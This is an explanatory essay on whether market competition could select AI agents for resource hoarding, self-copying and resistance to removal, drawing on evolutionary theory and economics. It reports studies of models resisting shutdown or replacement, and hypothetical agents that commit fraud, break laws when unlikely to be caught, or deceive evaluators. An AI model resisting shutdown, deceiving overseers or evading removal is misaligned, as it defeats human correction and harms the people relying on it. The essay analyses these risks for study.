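# Would Market Competition Push AI Agents Towards Life-Like Behaviour?

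## What does it mean to say that AI agents could become life-like?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or money. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to build a website will open a browser, write the code, run it, fix what breaks and perhaps buy the domain name. Some researchers expect that competition in a large economy of agents would work like natural selection, with the agents best at gathering resources, keeping themselves running and multiplying coming to dominate, whether or not anyone wanted that. Others think the comparison is misleading, because people decide which AI systems to build, buy and delete. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace the idea to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are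 to people.

### Agent A

A fictional example from an online essay illustrates the idea. Agent A is a coding program with a simple long-term memory, a web browser, a code editor and a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creator, an engineer, puts $50 in the wallet, tells it to complete freelance programming jobs and keep the earnings there, and leaves it to work alone. Agent A wins a $40 job to build a web page with an email sign-up form. It makes a $10 profit after paying $30 in fees to the company whose language model it runs on. Such companies charge by the token, a short fragment of text.

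The engineer also told Agent A to start a copy of itself once its balance passes $150, give the copy $50 and teach it everything it has learned. By then Agent A has found that it wastes money repeating failed repairs, so Agent B starts with a note to log every repair it attempts. B gets past its first bug using half the tokens. Among later copies, Agent F undercuts the going rate, wins far more work and passes its low pricing on to its descendants, while Agent G bids for harder jobs, fails at them and runs out of money.

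Agent A is self-sustaining, meaning it earns enough to pay for its own computing without further help from a person. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state that such an agent breaks even when its expected revenue over a day or a week at least equals the combined cost of running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. Agent A's note about debugging targets the last of these costs. If the note halved the total, the cost of a $40 job would fall from $30 to $15 and the profit would rise from $10 to $25. An agent that starts with $50 and copies itself once it has more than $150 would then need five such jobs instead of eleven. With margins this thin, a small saving makes a large difference to how fast a line of agents can grow.

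Life-like behaviour in an agent means gathering resources, keeping itself running, making copies that vary, and resisting removal. Agent A clearly does the first three. It collects money, spends it on its own upkeep and makes copies that differ from it. Most of these differences are deliberate, unlike random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes learned improvements that later agents inherit as Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. It keeps "Darwinian" for selection among variants that already exist. In the story, B inheriting a lesson is Lamarckian, and G going broke is Darwinian.

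Resistance to removal is harder to find in the story. Nothing suggests that Agent A would have interfered if the engineer had come back and stopped the program. The closest example is a later descendant, Agent S, which takes advance payments, delivers nothing, and has copied itself dozens of times before the freelance sites detect the fraud. Agent S is hard to remove because it is in too many places. Real software can also have some of these marks without the others. Most computer viruses copy themselves but, as Boudry and Friederich point out, without any source of variation.

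*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes an organism as a continuous flow in which resources come in, the body uses them to rebuild itself, and waste goes out. If the flow is interrupted, the organism dies. On this account, a language model has no such flow. Data-centre staff and equipment keep the electricity coming, the supply plays no part in the model's decisions, and the model would simply stop if the power failed. That seems right for a chatbot but less so for Agent A, whose running costs limit which jobs it can afford to take and whose activity ends when its wallet is empty. However, Agent A makes none of its own parts and rents servers that somebody else repairs, so it can be called life-like but not alive.

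An AI agent could become life-like without being conscious. Qu and colleagues assume that current models have no self-consciousness, but still regard agents that fund and copy themselves as a near-term possibility. Similarly, "selfish" in evolutionary writing means spreading at the expense of others, with or without intent. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat both. The fluke does this without malice, and an agent could likewise behave as if it were trying to spread without having that aim.

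### Who can switch an agent off today

Almost every agent now in use has a person or a company behind it. For example, a shop that uses an agent to answer customers' emails opened the account, set the task and pays the bill. A developer owns the model, and a cloud company may own the machines. Any of the three can stop the agent. The shop can close its account, the developer can block access to the model, and the cloud company can shut down the server. Qu and colleagues describe termination at this stage as "trivial".

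Courts also do not treat an AI system as a legal actor, so liability usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability suit go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Because an agent is not a legal actor, it cannot legally own money. But Agent A has the cryptographic key to a wallet, which gives it control of the funds regardless of who legally owns them.

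Earning enough to pay its own running costs gives an agent only limited independence. If it runs on a single host, whoever controls that host can stop it, however much money it has. According to Qu and colleagues, persistence becomes practical only later, when an agent can start new copies on other machines faster than anyone takes the old ones down. When the engineer walked away from Agent A, the person most likely to notice a problem was gone, but the model's developer and the freelance site could still cut the agent off.

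### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that competition would make agents life-like, and that people would be stuck with the result, needs three claims:

1. Markets select among AI agents.
2. That selection favours life-like traits.
3. The result is hard to reverse, even for wealthy owners.

Market selection is the process by which profit and loss determine which firms, agents or designs spread and which disappear. Agent F's line grows and Agent G's ends without anyone choosing between them. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies, and between armies, will select among AI systems in general in the same way. But that might not happen if, for example, one developer supplied everybody with the same model and replaced it on its own schedule, because an agent's earnings would then have little effect on which design came next.

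Markets could also select strongly without favouring life-like traits. Intense selection by breeders has made dogs obedient. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they doubt that even intense competition would reward selfishness while people select for docility. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which agents copy themselves and no person chooses the survivors. Agent A's customers pay for web pages and have no interest in whether it survives. Its survival depends on sales only because the engineer let it keep its earnings and told it to multiply. If the engineer had taken the money every night and given no instruction to copy, an equally skilled agent would have shown almost none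 of the four marks.

The claim about reversal answers an obvious objection, that the people who own the data centres and the shares would have every reason to stop a process that threatened them, and the means to do it. Hendrycks expects that agents embedded in power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives would be difficult to remove. Perfectly obedient agents could be difficult to remove too, since a society can come to depend on a tool that has no tendency to spread by itself. So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a simulated market in which greedy agents get rich would be evidence about what selection favours, but not about whether an owner could have shut them down.

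### Reasoning and selection as routes to self-preservation

Writers on AI risk usually explain self-preservation through instrumental convergence, which involves neither a market nor evolution. Agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful, and staying switched on is one of them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an early version of this argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in which any efficient goal-directed system tends to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This requires no instinct, because being disabled would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any goal. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Boudry repeats a line by the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Agent A would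 be preserving itself for this reason if it noticed that the engineer was about to close its account and moved the money elsewhere so that it could finish its jobs.

Philosophers disagree about whether agents will pursue whatever is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something is useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he has other aims too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to self-preservation. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals, but nobody can infer that the agent will try to stay on without knowing its other goals and how much weight it gives each one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who gives no better than even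 odds that such an agent would choose what promotes its survival. Boudry's own counterexample is the chess program, which plays to win but does not resist being unplugged a move before checkmate.

Experiments find the behaviour in current models, though unevenly. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives a tool-using agent a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or passing its work to a replacement. In 26.4% of episodes the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change, and in 70% of those the person didn't get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power (69% of episodes). The researchers deliberately built most of the pressures into the scenarios, so these rates describe high-pressure situations rather than ordinary use, and the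 researchers make no claim about intent. But some of the pattern looks like the coffee argument. Agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

Selection can produce self-preservation without any reasoning. Imagine 100 agents that do the same work equally well. Half keep some money in reserve, because an old prompt happened to include that instruction, and half spend everything. Suppose lean periods bankrupt one in ten of the spenders each month and one in fifty of the savers. After a year, about 14 spenders and 39 savers remain, so savers make up nearly three-quarters of the population. After two years they make up close to nine in ten, even though no agent has changed its behaviour or thought about its future.

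The reasoning route can occur in a single agent that is never copied, provided it plans well enough. Selection needs a population, lasting differences between agents, and time, but it can work on quite stupid agents. Müller and colleagues, quoted in Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), think evolvable AI might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. The two routes can also conflict, because an agent that reasons about protecting its goal has grounds to make exact copies of itself, and selection cannot act on copies that don't differ.

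They also call for different remedies. Boudry suggests giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that always yield to further instructions. This might well deal with an agent that reasons its way to staying on, but it would do less about selection, because one compliant agent does not prevent a less compliant one from spreading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that people will build in self-preservation on purpose, some only because they want a more human-like companion. Selection would act on that trait in the same way as on one that began as a bug.

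Boudry considers selection a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence, because selection has demonstrably produced selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation connect. He adds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation between models, which gives selection something to act on. Rates of self-preservation ran from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two models from one developer, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were near opposite ends of that range. Buyers who disliked stalling would drop the models with high rates, but a population of unsupervised agents that covered their own costs might lose the compliant ones instead. Whether market competition pushes agents towards life-like behaviour is a question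 about selection, so the answer could be yes even if no agent ever reasons about its own survival.

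## How can a market act like natural selection?

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals have to differ (variation), they have to resemble the ones they come from (heredity), and some variants have to spread faster than others (differential propagation). Agent A's descendants meet all three. Agent F charges less than its relatives, its copies also charge less, and it leaves more copies than Agent G. These conditions don't depend on DNA. As Hendrycks points out, Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* decades before anyone understood DNA's role in inheritance.

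### Firms that profit without aiming to

The economist Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to firms in 1950. Managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice will maximise profit, though economists usually assumed that firms did maximise it. Alchian argued that managers don't need to know, because firms that happen to make money stay open, firms that lose money close, and others imitate the ones that seem to be doing well. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, every car still moving is on that road, even though no driver knew where the petrol was.

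In the 1980s, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* proposed that a firm's routines, such as a rule for setting prices or a schedule for reordering stock, could play the part of genes. A firm that does well grows and uses its routines on a larger scale, while one that does badly looks for new routines, often by copying a competitor. For example, a bakery might keep a month's flour only because its founder was anxious. If a shortage then closes the bakeries that buy flour weekly, keeping a month's supply becomes normal in the trade, and new owners pick up the habit without knowing where it came from.

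Language-model agents can go through the same process. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had agents answer arithmetic problems for money and removed the ones that went bankrupt. New agents started with altered copies of the successful agents' instructions. The population therefore shifted towards whatever the market paid for, even though the agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market paid.

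This only works if a business's profit depends on its habits. If the bakeries that closed had only been unlucky with their landlords, the survivors' storerooms would be no fuller than average and no habit would spread. The market also has to stay roughly the same for a while, because a habit that is profitable in a shortage may waste money by the time everyone has copied it.

### What multiplies, and who copies it

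The unit of selection is the thing that multiplies or disappears. An economy of AI agents has at least four such units, and people control some much more closely than others.

| Unit | What varies | What carries over | Who copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) | Skill, running cost, readiness to obey | The file itself, or the data and methods behind it | The developer, or anyone once the file is public |
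| Prompts and tooling | Instructions, saved notes, choice of tools | Text and code | Users, companies or the agent itself |
| Firms | Routines | Routines, software, trained staff | Managers who expand the firm and rivals who imitate it |
| Pools of capital | Rules for investing and paying out | The rule, along with the money that follows it | Owners who reinvest and investors who move their money |

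Model weights clearly meet two of Lewontin's conditions, since developers offer many different models and customers run some far more than others. Heredity is less straightforward. Ten thousand running copies of one model are identical, so selection has no differences to act on until the developer trains a successor. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes systems of this kind as showing "persistence without descent". They keep improvements through retraining but have no parents or offspring, so Rainey does not count the process as Darwinian.

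Hendrycks requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Web browsers, one of his examples, evolve without having offspring. People stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft moved on to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. This weaker requirement seems good enough for working out which traits become common. But under it, the developer still decides what carries over from one model to the next, which is more control than a dog breeder has.

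Shared weights also make it unclear what counts as an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that a failure in the shared weights or infrastructure can hit every instance in a lineage at once. It uses a model by Brennan and Lo in which each individual picks one of two actions with a probability that it inherits. Suppose the actions are renting from a cheap host or an expensive one, and either host might one day ban every agent of this design. Any single copy saves money at the cheap host, but if all the copies rent there, a ban by that host ends the lineage. A lineage that splits its copies evenly between the hosts would survive a ban by either one, so over a long enough period selection favours it, even though half its copies pay the higher price.

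Prompts and tooling change faster than weights, and many more people can change them. Every agent in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment ran on the same fixed model. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the experiment picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had a language model rewrite its prompt for the replacement. So the population evolved while the weights stayed the same. A developer who tightly controls a model can still have little control over selection among prompts and tooling, because customers try out instructions, drop the ones that fail and pass on the ones that work. Agent A doesn't even need a customer to do this, because it writes the notes that its copies inherit.

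Firms vary and compete, but Rainey notes that they don't ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change this. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and way of making decisions in a portable AI system, someone could install that system elsewhere and recruit new staff around it. The new firm would resemble the old one much as offspring resemble a parent. Competition might then favour the combinations of business and AI that spread most reliably, and those combinations would probably keep the employees who went along with the system. A fast-food franchise already works a little like this, with a manual in place of the AI, but Rainey calls his analysis speculative.

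Selection within firms can also work against selection between them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies multi-level selection, the idea that selection can act on both groups and their members, to economic organisations. Competition inside a group may favour selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones. For example, two firms might each have 100 agents. The first has 80 agents that share what they learn and 20 that hoard it, and the second has 20 sharers and 80 hoarders. Hoarders multiply 10% faster than sharers in both firms, but the first firm wins far more business. Its sharers grow from 80 to 120 and its hoarders from 20 to 33, while in the second firm the sharers stay at 20 and the hoarders grow from 80 to 88. The hoarders' share rises within each firm but falls from 50% to 46% across the two firms combined.

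Pools of capital vary in the rule attached to the money. A pool needs no offspring, because it can spread by growing. For example, a fund that earns 5% a year and pays out 4% will grow by about two-thirds in fifty years, while one that earns the same and pays out nothing will grow to more than eleven times its original size. The rule lasts as long as an owner, a contract or a program keeps it in place. In Agent A's case, the engineer set the rule and could have changed it.

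### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions establish whether selection can happen but not which traits it will favour. The Price equation, from work by George Price in the early 1970s, gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

**Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z)**

- z is how much of the trait an agent has, z̄ is the average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average.
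- f is the agent's fitness, meaning how many agents it contributes to the next generation, counting itself if it survives. f̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(f, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.
- z′ is the average value of the trait among an agent's copies, so z′ − z measures how far they differ from the original. E takes the average of this difference, giving more weight to agents that leave more copies.

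Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, calls the first part the selection term and the second the mutation term.

Suppose half the agents in a population keep a reserve of money for themselves. These agents have a z of 1 and the rest have a z of 0, so z̄ is the share that keeps a reserve. If the reserve helps agents through months when they earn little, keepers might have a fitness of 1.2 against 1.0 for the others. Average fitness is then 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten rounds with the same fitness values, keepers would make up 86% of the population.

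Now suppose that buyers dislike agents that hold money back, and give them so much less work that their fitness falls to 0.9. Average fitness is 0.95, the covariance is −0.025, and the share of keepers falls to 47.4%. After ten rounds it would be about 26%. The agents are the same in both cases, but the covariance changes sign because selection comes from customers instead of bankruptcy.

In a real market, both effects would probably happen at once. If the reserve still raises fitness to 1.2 and buyers then cut it by 10%, keepers' fitness is 1.08 and their share still rises, to 51.9%. Buyers would have to cut keepers' fitness by more than a sixth to make their share fall. So customers' preference for agents without the trait reverses the trend only if it outweighs the trait's benefit to survival.

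The mutation term covers changes that happen during copying. Suppose one in ten copies of a reserve-keeping agent loses the instruction to keep a reserve because somebody tidied up the prompt. In the market where keepers have the advantage, selection still adds 4.5 points to their share, but faulty copying removes 5.5, so the share falls to 49.1%. Changes during copying may also have affected a version of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment with no payments, where the researchers removed agents at random. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, apparently because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to add instructions to work more carefully. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it shows why a change in a population of agents is not by itself evidence of selection.

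In Harris's model, people control the first term by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get, which sets f. The AI programs control the second by designing their own successors, which sets z′. Harris shows that average fitness need not rise under these conditions, although with perfect copying it could never fall. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which then designs an even worse one, leaving people with nothing better to choose from.

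Harris also proves that average fitness will climb to the highest level the programs can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have a ceiling, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only make copies of itself. Roughly speaking, older versions that are good must continue to be copied. If each new generation of AI completely replaces the last, selection on AI designs could therefore be weaker than the speed of AI development suggests.

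The Price equation describes how a population changed but doesn't explain why. *From Firms to Computation* notes that the equation rests on covariances alone and makes no assumptions about causes. Anyone who predicts that selfish agents will spread therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that selfishness is correlated with fitness in that market.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

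The first premise starts from competition between companies. In Hendrycks's story, a company that hands work to an AI checks the results carefully at first, but after months without a mistake it stops, because checking costs money. Later it gives the AI vaguer goals, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. In a popular version of the argument, Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, this continues until even the chief executive's role is "largely nominal". As AI systems take over the design of their successors, the successors are shaped less by human intentions and more by which designs survive.

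Selection also needs variety among agents, and Hendrycks expects plenty of it. Armies, companies and individuals will want different things from their agents, and a mixed group of AI systems tends to make better decisions than a single one. He considers it highly improbable that trustworthy researchers at one laboratory, like his fictional OpenMind, would sell everybody the same well-behaved algorithm at a reasonable price.

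His evidence that competition weakens safety comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games and was much stronger, but its reasoning was harder to follow. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to produce bomb-making instructions. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience. Customers can tolerate a tool that nobody understands, but they will soon notice if it ignores instructions.

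For the second premise, Hendrycks lists traits that could help an AI system spread, such as being useful or merely appearing useful. An agent built into a company's daily operations is also more likely to still be in use a year later. Weak constraints could help too. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Even if it rarely does, Hendrycks expects it to outcompete the first over time.

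The last example depends on what happens to agents that get caught. If an agent loses all its customers after one discovered fraud, the extra options could lower its fitness on average. Hendrycks claims that agents with these options will "generally" do better, which seems plausible where detection is rare and penalties are small. It is much less obvious for an agent whose business depends on its reputation or, as Boudry and Friederich object, for one that people have chosen for its docility.

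The claim that markets favour selfish AI also depends on how broadly "selfish" is defined. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless as selfish, even if the AI has no idea what a human being is. That definition would also cover the power loom. It makes the claim easy to accept, since companies obviously buy machines that replace labour. But life-like behaviour is a narrower category, so evidence of automation is not evidence that agents will hoard money or resist being switched off.

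### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for this and argues that none of them would make AI agents kind to people.

Kin selection works through shared genes. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help relatives spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. If we treat two identical copies of an AI agent as having a relatedness of 1, selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. Relatedness between an agent and a person is close to zero, so no benefit would be large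 enough. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another. He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that people would not want AI to treat them the way people treat cows.

Reciprocity doesn't require relatedness. One party helps another because it expects a favour in return, or because a reputation for helping attracts help from others. Both last only while others have something to offer. Hendrycks notes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and thinks AI systems far more capable than any human would have just as little reason to cooperate with us.

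However, people can be worth dealing with because of what they own as well as what they can do. Agent A may become a better programmer than any of its customers, but it still needs their money, a rented server and access to somebody else's model. As long as people control these things, an agent that cheats them risks losing what it needs. Hendrycks's point about reciprocity becomes much stronger in an economy where agents can buy everything they need from other agents.

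Group selection has a similar problem. Groups whose members cooperate may outcompete groups whose members don't, as the sharing firm did in the example above. But Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of people and AI systems would beat a group of AI systems alone only if the people added something. Selection between groups can also make them more hostile to each other. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but viciously attack other troops.

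Finally, Hendrycks considers the hope that more intelligent agents will be more moral. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that an AI which knows them will act on them. He allows that all three might hold but would not bet humanity's future on it. For instance, an AI that reasoned its way to maximising total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

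These replies give more reason not to rely on evolved kindness than to expect AI to be hostile. A dishwasher does what its owner wants without any kinship or exchange of favours. The lack of evolved altruism matters mainly for agents whose survival no longer depends on human choices.

### Danger without selfishness

In their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao accept that evolving AI could be dangerous but reject the usual explanation, that the danger comes from selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues include them among those who warn that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. Other researchers' results suggest at least two ways selection could do harm without favouring selfish agents.

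Like natural selection, a market can change one trait by selecting for another that is correlated with it. Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token they produced, but neither rewarded nor penalised wrong answers. The population came to use fewer tokens, and its accuracy collapsed, because a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes in arithmetic. The researchers remark that agents which cost little and give useless answers resemble the selfish agents Hendrycks describes, though no agent in the experiment was pursuing its own interests. A company that selected agents only to reduce its computing bill could also end up with less accurate ones.

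Selection can also favour deception when people do the selecting. Harris considers an AI system whose fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving human evaluators. A program with an ability of 8 that deceives nobody scores 8. One with an ability of 7 that gains 3 points by deception scores 10, and one with an ability of 8 that gains the same 3 points scores 11. Evaluators who always pick the highest score will end up with programs that are both capable and deceptive, even though they were only looking for ability. Harris thinks objective tests would reduce this risk because they would leave no human judgement to deceive.

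High average quality may not be enough either. Harris shows that almost every program in a population can approach the highest reachable fitness while a few bad ones keep appearing. These make less difference as they become rarer if the harm each can do is limited, but even a very small share might be too many if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe.

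## Would competition reward agents that gather and keep resources?

The Price equation implies that a trait spreads by selection only if it is correlated with fitness. For most AI agents today, fitness depends on the deployer, the person or company that runs the agent and pays for it. A deployer who wants profit may be willing to let an agent act without approval but not to let it keep its earnings.

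### Reinvesting earnings

Suppose two agents each earn 20% a period on the capital they control. Agent P pays 90% of its return to its owner, so its capital grows by 2% a period. Agent K pays out 40%, so its capital grows by 12%. If P starts with $99 and K with $1, K catches up after about 49 periods, when each has roughly $260. After 100 periods K has 99% of their combined capital, even though the two are equally good at their work and nobody has to want K to dominate.

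This example leaves out the money that P's owner receives. Over the 49 periods, P pays out about $1,460 and K about $170. P's owner could spend the $1,460, but if she immediately reinvests each payout in whichever agent is earning most, her capital grows by the full 20% a period and reaches about $750,000 by the time K has $258. Some of her money may end up in K, but only because she chose to put it there. The example therefore shows that people end up with more capital if they save their money than if they spend it, which is true for anybody. Money that stays inside an agent grows no faster than money that an owner takes out and reinvests.

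Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, make the same distinction formally. They first model an economy with no capital market, where each owner has one firm and can save only by leaving money in it. Among equally patient owners, those whose firms consistently earn the highest returns drive out the rest. When Blume and Easley add a capital market, selection acts on investors instead of firms, and whether a firm survives depends on who funds it. If every investor forecasts correctly, bad firms never get funded, so there are none for selection to remove. If some investors are wrong, they can keep an unprofitable firm open indefinitely by putting in more money. An AI agent that loses money could likewise survive for as long as overoptimistic backers kept funding it.

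Most deployers are in the second kind of economy, since they can move money out of an agent's account in minutes. Taxes and fees on payouts would give some advantage to agents that keep their earnings, but it might be small. Suppose P's owner loses 5% of every payout before reinvesting it in an agent. Her capital still grows by 19.1% a period. The capital of a rival agent that kept everything would grow by 20%, and if it started with 1% of the capital, it would need about 610 periods to catch up.

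The risk of bankruptcy is a better reason to keep money inside an agent. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary at random and which closes when its capital runs out. Each extra dollar inside the firm earns less than the one before, so an owner who wants to maximize the value of the payouts will let capital build up to a certain level and take out everything above it. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out. For example, a firm with a 1 in 200 chance each month of losing its whole reserve has a 55% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% chance of lasting fifty.

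A firm that always pays its owners less than its average earnings can build an ever larger reserve, and has some chance of surviving forever. Dutta and Radner show that, if new firms are varied enough and investors will accept less than the highest possible return, almost all the firms left after a long time will not have maximised profit. This is the best support in economic theory for the idea that competition favours firms that hoard, even though hoarding makes their owners poorer.

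However, the result assumes that a bankrupt firm stays closed. Dutta and Radner suggest that this is because raising new money is costly, but restarting a software agent costs little. If the coding agent with the $50 wallet ran out of money, the engineer could add another $50 and keep running the same program with the same notes. So a large reserve would matter a lot among agents that nobody tops up, but much less where owners add money to the agents they like.

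A profit-seeking deployer would probably let an agent keep enough money to pay a surprise bill or take on a larger job. If she let it keep more, she couldn't use the extra money elsewhere and could lose all of it if the agent made a mistake or someone hacked its wallet.

### Which investors end up with the money

If selection acts on investors, it may favour those with accurate beliefs. An old argument in economics is that these investors gain wealth because they win their bets against everybody else. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of this. Among investors who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper, and the market drives out those who don't.

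Suppose demand for coding work is equally likely to rise or fall each month, and investors can bet on either. Each month, a careful investor puts half her wealth on each outcome, while an overconfident one puts 70% of his on a rise and 30% on a fall. After one rise and one fall, the overconfident investor's wealth has been multiplied by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the careful investor's by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, leaving out the prices of the bets, which affect both equally. His wealth relative to hers has fallen to 84% of what it was. After ten rises and ten falls, it is down to about 17%.

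Patience matters as well. Economists measure it with a discount factor, which is how much a benefit next period counts compared with the same benefit now. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

**s = log β − I**

- β is the investor's discount factor. In their main example it is also the share of wealth that the investor reinvests each period instead of spending.
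- I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. If the true chance of a rise is ρ and the investor believes it is r, then I = ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r)). It is zero when the beliefs are correct.

If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose the careful investor spends 10% of her wealth each month, so her β is 0.90 and her index is −0.105. The overconfident investor spends only 1%, so his β is 0.99. His mistaken beliefs lower his index by 0.087, but at −0.097 it is still higher than hers. He therefore ends up with all the wealth, and a bet that pays $1 if demand rises ends up costing 70 cents when it is worth 50.

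Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove more generally that in complete markets, where investors can trade on every possible outcome, survival depends only on investors' discount factors and beliefs, not on their willingness to take risks.

For AI agents, patience is probably the more important half of this result. An agent that controls its own money has no living expenses, so it could reinvest everything left after its running costs. In these models it would act like an extremely patient investor, and might outlast better-informed people who live off their wealth. But if a person decides how much the agent pays out, the result depends on that person's patience.

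The result can fail when markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset. Rational investors see that it is overpriced, so they save less and spend more now. This is their best choice, but their wealth shrinks while the optimists' grows. Markets for AI agents would surely be incomplete, since nobody sells insurance against, say, a cloud company banning every agent of a particular design.

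Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection for correct beliefs can fail when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. An economy in which capital earns 20% a period may well be growing too quickly for the theorem to apply. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, finds that lucky traders with wrong beliefs can do better than skilled ones in a market with a continuum of traders, an idealisation of a very large crowd. If millions of agents trade, the richest might therefore be the luckiest rather than the most skilled.

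Selection can also be very slow. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) calculates how long an investor with slightly wrong beliefs keeps a large share of the market. When the true chance of an event is 50%, the wealth of an investor who believes it is 51% falls relative to an accurate rival's by only about 0.02% a period, so it takes around 3,500 periods to halve. That is nearly 300 years of monthly bets, though a trading agent might make that many bets in a day.

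These theorems show that capital tends to accumulate with those who spend little and, under fairly strict conditions, with those who forecast well. A pension fund with a cautious payout rule fits that description as well as any AI agent does. None of the theorems implies that greedy or uncontrolled agents will win.

### Acting without human approval

Deployers have a more direct reason to want agents that act alone. An agent that needs permission for every step can work only as fast as somebody can answer, and it may sit idle overnight. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and receives finished code changes to review by morning, which it couldn't do if a person had to approve each command.

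Approval also costs money. Suppose a developer earning $60 an hour spends 30 seconds reviewing each request, which comes to 50 cents. If one action in 10,000 would do $20,000 of damage, the expected damage is $2 an action. The review is easily worth 50 cents if the developer catches every dangerous action, but not if she catches only one in ten, which saves 20 cents an action.

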